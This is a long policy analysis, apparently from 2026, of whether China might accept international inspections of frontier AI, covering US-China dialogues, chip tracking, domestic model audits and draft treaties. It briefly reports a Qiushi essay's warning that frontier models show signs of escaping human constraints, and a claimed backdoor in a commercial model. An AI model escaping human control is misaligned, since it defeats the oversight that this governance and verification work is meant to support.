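Before 2026, Chinese and American officials had held one round of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat those talks mainly as a way to stabilize relations, as it had once used climate talks, while the American side focused on security and risk. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they arranged no way to check compliance.

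During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to resume talks between their governments on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry confirming the agreement, but the ministry named no topics. According to The Wire China, American media had reported that the summit would cover unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools, but neither government had confirmed this.

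China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University had expected the trade teams to coordinate the talks and steer them towards export controls and other trade matters. Trade negotiators are well placed to bargain over chips and have little reason to start with inspections.

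Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But immediately afterwards the two governments announced that they had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due in November, and had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

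Unlike an inspection, the incident channel would give Washington no right to see the evidence or send anyone to look. If a Chinese model broke into an American computer system, Beijing would decide whether to tell Washington and how much to tell it. Even the yearly declarations under the chemical treaty go further, because members have to file them and inspectors can check them. The two governments haven't said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

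US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected that in November the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the agreement did not list testing.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, which Xinhua published the same day, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue, and there seems to be no public record of a separate session that month.

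The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not launch major operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account includes only the general line about human control. Neither side has explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would also be very hard to check. An officer who spends two seconds on each target a computer suggests, and approves them all, is still involved in the decision, and an inspector who examined the software might not be able to tell this from careful judgment.

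| 2026 | What the governments announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | they would hold official talks on AI | topics and responsible agencies |
| September, trade talks | they had held a first session on AI | what they discussed |
| September, Washington | a continuing dialogue and an incident channel | staffing, and which incidents to report |
| November, Shenzhen | closer coordination and human control, according to China; human involvement in military decisions as well, according to the United States | how either would work |

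There is no sign that the United States asked for inspections, so these texts don't amount to a Chinese refusal. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews. Still, China's delegate asked for effective verification of a chemical weapons ban in 1987, almost six years before there was a treaty to sign, but the Chinese government doesn't seem to have made a similar request about AI.

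China has also stopped using channels of this kind when relations soured. It cancelled its regular talks with the United States on safety at sea in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends these talks as a model because they have survived for a long time by staying narrow. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

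### Sovereignty, equal rights and human control

China's official position on AI has been fairly stable since it published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system, and that anyone who supplies AI to another country must respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back, an objection plainly aimed at American export controls.

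The same document calls for tests suited to each system's level of risk, and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. These measures could be a first step towards verification, but the initiative doesn't specify who should do the reviewing. The most natural reading is that each country's own government would. China's action plan of July 2025 similarly proposed systems for testing AI and for sharing information about threats, but no international inspectors.

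The arms control white paper of November 2025 deals more with weapons. It calls for military AI to stay under human control and for major powers to act with restraint, and it defends every country's right to use technology peacefully. It describes how China carries out the chemical treaty, including the number of inspections, but proposes no inspections for AI.

China has endorsed some non-binding statements on military AI, including one at an international summit in The Hague in February 2023. It did not endorse the more detailed statement issued in Seoul in September 2024, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the final document at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. None of these statements would have brought in inspectors, so China's refusals probably reflect its dislike of the wording or the sponsors more than its position on access to its data centres.

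These principles could be compatible with AI inspections. An agreement that froze China behind the United States would be hard to reconcile with the equal right to develop AI, but one that set the same limit for both countries would not. The chemical treaty also combines inspections with a promise not to hamper members' development, and China likes that promise. Sovereignty isn't a decisive objection either, because a government that ratifies a treaty consents to its inspections, as China did with the chemical treaty in 1997.

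All these documents therefore leave open whether the Chinese government means to accept inspections on good terms or refuse them. They are useful mainly as a guide to China's likely demands. It would want the rules to apply equally to American companies, and it would probably want to negotiate them in a body where it had influence. It has pushed for the United Nations to play the main role and has launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

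Xi's remarks fit this pattern. According to Xinhua, he told Trump at the White House in September that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He was presumably complaining about export controls. But inspections are also a way for rivals to guard against each other, and an agreement on frontier AI would need both governments to accept that openly.

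### The Qiushi essay and the fear of losing control

A government that seriously feared AI might accept terms it would otherwise refuse. The best recent sign of such fear in China is "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

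The *Qiushi* essay continues a trend of party statements about AI safety. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. But *Qiushi* publishes what the party wants its officials to study, and publication there does not amount to a decision by the leadership. The party's plans for AI in the economy and the armed forces have not become more cautious.

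A small calculation shows how much a change in perceived danger could matter. Suppose that an inspected limit on frontier training would cost China 40 units in lost military and economic gains and exposed secrets, and that restraining American companies would be worth 25. China would refuse. Now suppose its leaders think that uncontrolled AI might cause a disaster costing 1,000 units, and that the agreement would halve the risk. (All these numbers are invented.)

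| Perceived chance of disaster without an agreement | Value of halving it | Total benefit | Decision at a cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 30 | refuse |
| 3% | 15 | 40 | indifferent |
| 10% | 50 | 75 | accept |

A modest change in belief is enough to reverse the decision because the possible loss is so large. China had no similar reason to join the chemical treaty, since nobody thought that nerve agent in an American depot might escape and harm China.

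The result depends on whether the agreement reduces the danger. If Chinese leaders expected American companies to cheat without getting caught, and thought the agreement would cut the risk by only a tenth, they would have to put the chance of disaster at 15% before they were indifferent between accepting the agreement and rejecting it. Fear of disaster would therefore make China both more willing to open its own data centres and more insistent on access to American ones.

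Whether China wants an agreement also depends on whose AI Beijing fears. If it worries that a Chinese company will lose control of a model, it can regulate that company without foreign help. Only a fear that Americans will lose control of their models, or that a race will make both countries careless, gives it a reason to want an agreement. But a frightened government could also decide to build the most powerful systems first, believing it would handle them more safely.

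### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese academics who work on AI policy don't speak for their government, but many advise it and meet foreign officials on its behalf. In public, they have mostly proposed talks and technical exchanges.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, calls for the Chinese and US governments to name emergency contacts and set up a joint working group to compare ways of testing models and reporting incidents. Xiao thinks they should first cooperate against misuse by terrorists and criminals, where neither government has to suspect the other. Another article from the center calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two sides identify red lines both can accept.

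Xiao also writes that Beijing had called for technical rather than politicized discussions but by September had published no clear agenda or aims, so the Americans shaped much of the conversation. Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

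Some Chinese scientists have gone further than the policy scholars. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, prominent Chinese computer scientists have signed statements that call for research on verification and for red lines that governments can verify. These are probably the clearest Chinese endorsements of checks on frontier AI, though the signatories have no data centres of their own that they could open to inspectors.

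American experts are hardly more ambitious. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a discussion in Washington, where Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed "selective sharing". This would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not yet a suitable framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it.

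Even talks can raise the fear of exposure. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 former American officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade Americans that the talks were worthwhile, but a Chinese security official who read this argument in the South China Morning Post would have found a reason to keep the talks superficial and refuse inspections.

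### A joint paper on verification

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a paper on verification between the United States and China. Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to ask what the two countries could realistically check. The Chinese contributors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, and those based in the West include Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann.

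They start from the premise that a governance goal has to become a concrete claim before anyone can check it. Xi and Trump both endorse keeping AI under human control, but that goal is too vague for an inspector to check. An inspector can look for evidence for or against a specific claim, such as "no training run at this site used more than 10²⁵ operations between January and June."

The paper then discusses three approaches meant to complement one another, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. For the claim about the training run, oversight would presumably mean auditors or officials examining the developer's records and questioning its staff. Proof would mean technical evidence from the developer, perhaps cryptographic, that outsiders could test without seeing the model. Infrastructure would mean measurements from the chips, the network or the building.

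China's experience with chemical inspections has prepared it better for oversight than for the other two approaches, because oversight is what OPCW inspectors do. But oversight exposes the most to human visitors. The other two approaches could expose much less, though they require equipment or software that both governments trust, so the researchers pay particular attention to how the two countries could develop these tools together.

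They caution that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research and the involvement of public authorities and companies. They also present the work partly as preparation for more capable AI, which may call for more ambitious measures than governments would consider now.

The paper is good evidence that Chinese scholars can work publicly with foreigners on how to verify an AI agreement. This matters because similar specialists helped bring China into earlier arms control treaties. The paper is much weaker evidence about the government, which could let scholars explore an idea because doing so doesn't commit it to anything.

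### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

China's conduct over Nvidia's chips is the closest thing to a direct test of its attitude to AI verification technology. In May 2025 American legislators proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to build location verification into export-controlled AI chips. The aim was to catch smuggling, much of it to China.

A simple way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check reveals the chip's rough location but not what work it is doing. An AI agreement could use this method to confirm that declared chips had not moved to a secret site.

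In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and to supply documents. About two weeks earlier, Washington had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip to China. The regulator cited the American legislators' proposals and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

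The suspicion had some basis. In August Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing AI chips, to find out whether buyers were diverting them to China. In December it reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was running in, although installing it would be optional for customers.

China's objection to chip tracking suggests that it might also resist AI inspections, because tracking is one of the least revealing checks that anyone has proposed. But the objection is limited evidence, because the tracking was for enforcing American export controls against China. China had not agreed to it, could not examine how it worked and would have learned nothing in return about chips in the United States. Chemical inspections differ on all three points. China accepted the rules, its officials check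 the inspectors' equipment on arrival, and American factories receive the same inspections.

The summons may also have had commercial motives. Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 at the time, and a security scare helped Chinese chipmakers, so it is hard to know how frightened the regulator was. China would probably reject verification devices that an American company designed and that Chinese engineers could not take apart, but it might accept devices that the two countries had built together.

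The distrust has since spread from chips to models. Xiao reports that a Chinese vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The United States has also restricted Chinese robots and power equipment on security grounds. Separately, location checks on American chips would cover less and less of China's computing. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own.

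China has given way on a similar issue before. For more than a decade it refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, arguing that audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would expel those companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing audit files. The files were not military, but the case shows that China's objections on state secrecy grounds can be negotiable when the consequences of refusal are serious enough.

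### How China inspects its own developers

Chinese regulators already have much of the access to AI companies that an international inspector would want. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how large the data set is, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. The company must provide technical help, and the officials must keep its trade secrets confidential.

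Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought not to answer. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested models themselves, and that one team had worked from a conference room at a company's office. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the national registration process, and companies were still registering new ones in September 2026.

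China's domestic oversight of AI shows that AI companies are not too complicated or secretive to inspect. If China joined an agreement, it would already have officials with legal powers over developers and some experience of examining models. The industry ministry and its local offices played much the same role for chemicals. China set up most of that system because of the treaty, but it has built the AI system for its own purposes.

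Those purposes differ from the ones an AI agreement would serve. The 2024 standard's first category of risk is content that violates "socialist core values", and many of the tests check whether a model will repeat banned political opinions. A model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into power grids. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese government bodies with an interest in AI, along with newer technical networks, but finds none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American inspectors or negotiators would therefore not know whom to deal with.

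A government that inspects its own companies can learn their secrets without revealing them to other countries. China could offer its domestic system as an alternative to foreign inspectors, with each government checking its own developers and reporting the results. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) lists China, the European Union and the United States among those that already require audits and reports from developers, but says that self-reporting doesn't remove the need for outside verification.

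Strong domestic control would give the United States another reason to insist on outside inspectors. China's regulators might well catch a Chinese company that broke an agreement against the government's wishes, but they could help the company hide a violation that the government had ordered.

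## Which of the conditions could be recreated for AI

An AI agreement with outside inspectors would probably have to offer China some of what the chemical treaty offered. Governments can't recreate the circumstances of 1997, when China was giving up weapons it hardly needed and Japan owed it a clean-up of abandoned chemical weapons. But other attractions came from the treaty's terms, and governments could write similar terms into an AI agreement. The United States would have to make most of these concessions.

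### Sparing the armed forces

The simplest way to reduce China's military loss is to limit inspections to dangers that both governments fear. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests that the two countries start by discussing models that help hackers, make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or make mistakes that could damage critical infrastructure. Similarly, shortly before the September 2026 talks, China's state television wanted them to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, which comes closer to verification than anything in the statements the two governments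 later published.

How much military loss this would avoid depends on the danger. Biology is closest to the chemical case. Both countries have renounced biological weapons, so neither could openly object that limiting models' ability to design germs would weaken its forces. Cyber operations are a much harder case, because a model that could help a criminal shut down a power grid could help the PLA do the same. The two governments could warn each other about criminals, but limiting models' cyber abilities would deprive China of one of the things it most wants from frontier models.

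Negotiators could instead write a broad limit and exempt military sites. The chemical treaty has no such exemption. It bans the weapon itself, so inspectors went to army depots to watch the weapons being destroyed, and they can be sent to any base for a challenge inspection. Under an AI agreement with a military exemption, inspectors would check commercial developers but not the computers that each side fears most. A government could also put a forbidden project at an exempt site.

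Even a small exemption for military data centres would leave a large loophole. 10,000 H100s could reach a cap of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, so an exempt data centre of that size could train a model with twelve times the permitted computation in a year. To prevent any violation within a year, negotiators would have to limit each country's exempt sites to about 800 such chips in total, which would be of little use to an army that wants AI in nearly all its operations.

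### Chips in return for inspections

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the best-known proposal to trade market access for inspection, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. An international agency would certify countries that regulated frontier AI properly, and members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to those countries. This restriction would work much like the chemical treaty's ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members.

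Belfield gave two reasons why withholding chips could be effective. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't rely on a stockpile for long. And many steps in chipmaking depend on one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of controlled nuclear equipment. But Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger at the chip controls and fear of Chinese spying. The proposal would still give China a way to regain access, which the export controls of the time did not.

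Washington probably could not make this offer credibly, because it has been granting access to chips in exchange for other things. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said had turned export controls into "something like a bargaining chip". In December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, again for a share of the revenue. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, according to FDD (2025). Rhodium Group, a research firm, saw the earlier decision to allow H20 sales partly as an admission that China's pressure over raw materials and antitrust investigations was working. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can get American chips without admitting inspectors, and that Washington may later cut off access again.

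Whether China would gain from accepting inspections in exchange for chips depends partly on how long it expects the supply to last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspections would expose secrets worth 40 units to China, and that a supply of the best American chips is worth 15 units a year. If Washington has a 25% chance of ending the supply each year, it would last four years on average and be worth 60 units, more than the secrets. If the chance is 50%, it would last two years on average and be worth only 30. Congress could make the promise of chips more reliable by writing it into law. The two sides could also trade in stages, with a shipment of chips after each round of inspections, so that China would have revealed less if the deliveries stopped.

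It is also unclear how much Beijing still wants the chips. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) reports that Beijing asked for looser controls as part of a trade deal in August 2025, but its complaint was that the controls stopped Chinese companies from making their own AI chips. Beijing has since shown little interest in the H200. Fudan University quotes Trump as saying in May 2026 that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to".

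China would probably value chipmaking equipment more than finished chips. But supplying the equipment would be a much bigger concession for the United States, because a factory can keep producing chips for many years, even if China leaves the agreement. Renting China computing power in foreign data centres would be the smallest concession, since the United States could cut it off at once, but for the same reason China would be unwise to depend on it.

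Certification might work better in the long run. A Chinese developer that passed inspection would get the right to sell its models in every member country, and China can't replace foreign customers the way it can learn to make its own chips. A certificate would be of little use now, because Chinese models already sell abroad without one. The Center for American Progress reports that the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight models but had taken none after American technology companies objected. Governments would first have to bar uncertified models from their markets, and China would call that another exclusive club.

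Many Americans who favour talks with China reject any exchange of this kind. Matt Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that AI safety is too complex for a government to do well as a half-hearted concession, and that the United States should walk away if China only wants looser chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the talks. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further in the most prominent American call for a slowdown. His September 2026 essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China would have had to accept a trade penalty along with the slowdown.

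Sheehan is probably right about safety research, which depends on people who want to solve the problem. The objection is weaker for inspections, because an inspector can count chips regardless of the host's motives. China joined the chemical treaty partly for what it could get from others, but it has still admitted hundreds of inspection teams.

### Equal limits on American companies

An AI agreement could also put limits on American developers. The Chinese state television post called for third-party audits of companies like Anthropic, and said that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it must first prove that they applied equally to its own companies.

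The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this demand already. The Commerce Department's export control order took Anthropic's best models off the market for weeks, while Chinese open-weight models faced no such restriction, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. That assessment seems too generous, because American officials and auditors would do the checking and American politicians could repeal the rules. Under the chemical treaty, China got international inspectors in American factories and a legal duty that binds the United States until it withdraws from the treaty.

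An equal limit would be politically difficult in Washington. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't. Trump wrote in a post that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune article. Chinese experts told Global Times that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

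Opinion outside the two governments may be less fixed. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) finds that China's technology and policy circles are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it outright, and that their reactions resemble those in the United States. China might therefore consider an American offer to limit American companies, even if it would dismiss a demand for Chinese restraint.

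Both sides would still argue over where to set a cap on compute. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China was always careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute cap offers the same opportunity because its level determines which side it constrains first.

### Equipment that both sides build

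If China helped design the equipment used for inspections, inspectors could learn less, and Beijing might worry less about what they could learn. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares several research fields and finds verification among the most suitable for joint work. It warns that cooperation can leak sensitive information and let a partner hide a backdoor in shared equipment.

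The Cold War is an encouraging precedent, because scientists could work out how to check an arms agreement before politicians were ready to put it into force. The American and Soviet governments signed a limit on the size of nuclear tests in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from the two countries measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking the limit.

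AI inspections could first be tried on a single rack of chips running a harmless model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of this kind, which the company is building around a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot is meant to let outsiders check a narrow claim, such as that the chips are running a model and not training one, without seeing the model's weights or data. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack such equipment and publish the results, including failures. Amodo develops hardware, so it has an interest in promoting the field. Neither project appears to include Chinese engineers.

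China would want to take the devices apart. If the partners built several hundred identical ones, each government could pick some at random to dismantle and install the rest. If someone had rigged a tenth of them, dismantling 20 would expose at least one about 88% of the time. This works only if engineers can recognize a rigged device when they open it, which is hard with a modern chip.

The money involved would be small compared with the price of a data centre. The political obstacles would be greater, since American export rules might prevent engineers from sharing the necessary chips and knowledge with Chinese partners. Some proposals would also build the limit into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which names the chemical treaty among its models, suggests tamper-proof caps on computation and chips that need a licence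 to run. These might leave human inspectors with less to do. But a chip that stops when its licence expires is close to what Chinese regulators accused Nvidia of selling, so Beijing would presumably insist on a share in issuing the licences.

### Support from developing countries

China cares most about its image when nearly everyone else, including developing countries, wants it to sign. An AI agreement could win developing countries' support by offering them benefits, as the chemical treaty tried to do by promising technology exchange. Belfield's proposed agency would have a duty to share the benefits of AI as well as to set safety rules. The richer members would most likely have to pay for the computing power and training.

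But developing countries might not want a limit on frontier models. Many of their companies use Chinese models because the models are cheap or free, and a cap on training would delay better ones. Their governments would be more likely to press China to accept inspections that left those models available.

Wide membership also makes negotiation slower. Lewis argues that every additional participant reduces the chance of a meaningful agreement, and that the United Nations is the wrong place to start. The United States and China could agree first and invite other countries later, but those countries would have had no part in writing the rules and would have less reason to defend them. China also wants the United Nations to play the main role, which would be another obstacle.

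### Three possible agreements

These concessions matter more for some agreements than others. The table applies the earlier list of drawbacks and benefits to three agreements. The ratings are judgments and assume that the United States accepts the same terms.

| | Exchange of incident reports | Inspection of declared civilian sites that train frontier models | Limits that also cover military computing |
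|---|---|---|---|
| Military loss | almost none | low, because it sets no limit | high |
| Exposure of secrets | low, since China chooses what to report | moderate to high, depending on the checks | very high |
| Economic loss | almost none | low | high |
| Administrative work | light | moderate, at fairly few sites | heavy |
| Trade reward needed | none | probably some | large, and perhaps still not enough |
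| Restraint on the United States | none | none, but earlier warning of American advances | strong |
| Gain in reputation | small | moderate | large if most countries want it |
| Relevance of the chemical precedent | slight, as nobody inspects anything | greatest | slight, as the military loss is so different |
| Likely Chinese response | acceptance, as with the planned incident channel | possible with good terms | refusal, unless its leaders are badly frightened |

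Inspecting civilian AI sites would be the closest equivalent to inspecting chemical plants. Developers would declare their data centres and large training runs, inspectors would check the declarations against what they found, and the companies could keep expanding. China has already accepted a similar arrangement for its chemical industry. China would also learn roughly how fast American developers were progressing, and because it is behind, it might learn more than it revealed.

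This agreement wouldn't stop either state from racing ahead. Each would learn sooner if its rival was doing so, and might respond by speeding up. The agreement would also miss military projects. It could still help the two governments prepare for a limit if they later wanted one, because inspectors would gain experience and both sides would have a baseline count of chips.

### A draft treaty that limits everyone

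In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, draft the most ambitious kind of agreement article by article. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until people know how to control it, which they think could take decades.

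The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 took about three times that many, so the ban would prevent China from training at a scale it has already reached. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, after the developer had disclosed its code and data. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to keep them in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so smaller groups of chips are fairly safe to ignore.

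The draft reproduces the chemical treaty's trade rule. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking equipment, however, even between members, would need the consent of an Executive Council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so the United States could block what China seems to want most. The draft also bans research into better AI chips and ways of making them. China would get easier access to American chips but would have to give up trying to match them.

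China would gain most from the restraint on American developers. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, and they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The draft would not exempt military data centres. It allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, but somebody would still have to confirm that the chips were not training a forbidden model. The draft acknowledges that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

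Challenge inspections for AI would be much easier for China to accept than those in the chemical treaty, because the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. This would suit two secretive governments, but the inspections would be little help when they suspected each other, and they would have to rely on routine monitoring, spies and whistleblowers.

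The draft's enforcement terms would require the most of China. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Under the chemical treaty, grave cases go to the United Nations, where China can veto any Security Council action. A country leaving MIRI's agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the chemical treaty, and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips before leaving. A Chinese government seems very unlikely to accept these terms to gain trade or prestige.

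Taiwan is another difficulty, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules and inspections without becoming a member, as it already does for nuclear material under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Beijing has tolerated that arrangement, but chips matter far more than nuclear material to Taiwan's economy and to the PLA's suppliers.

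The draft makes sense for a government that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025, so they describe a gradual path. It starts with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then exchange confidential lists of data centres every year and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to check them only after that. The yearly lists would resemble the declarations that China already files on its chemical plants. But a government could complete the easy early steps and then stop, so completing them would be weak evidence that it would accept the last one.

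### Acting without an agreement

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", which needs none of these conditions. Each country would regulate its own developers to avoid disasters at home, whatever the other did. Officials and scientists would meet to compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, and each side would get a better idea of how seriously the other took the risks. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus, and would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

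MacCarthy and Schonander support this approach. They offer as a model the 2024 statement by Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons, because each leader thought human control was sensible anyway and neither made it depend on the other.

The approach is realistic about what the two governments want now, and China's existing regulation shows that it will control its developers for its own reasons. But the approach works less well when safety means giving up an advantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country loses 2 units by testing its models and avoids 5 units of harm from domestic accidents. It will test them whatever its rival does. Now suppose that a country loses 10 units by slowing down, and that this reduces the shared danger by 6 units for each country. A country that slows down alone ends up 4 units worse off, while if both slow down, each ends up 2 units better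 off. Parallel action would produce the testing but not the slowdown, because each government would want proof that the other was slowing down too. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, proposes a middle course. The two countries would start with narrow measures against extreme risks and arrangements for managing crises, while investing in verification tools that could make later promises credible. This would leave inspections possible later without asking either country to accept them now.

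Lewis doubts that negotiators could make much progress until both governments see the same threat and believe they must act on it, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. China seems to think it can manage AI's risks without pausing development, and it may enter negotiations mainly to slow the Americans down.

This is a strong argument against a treaty like MIRI's. It is weaker against inspections of civilian sites, because governments sometimes accept inspections without a shared fear. The end of the Cold War helped the chemical treaty at least as much as any crisis did, although Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s had reminded governments what the weapons could do. China and America also had different reasons for joining, so they may not need to share the same view of AI. Both would still need to expect some benefit from AI inspections.

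### What an accident might change

A serious AI accident could create the fear that is now missing and give China a reason to accept losses that no trade reward would make up for. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, since an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that the party worries less about Chinese developers than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

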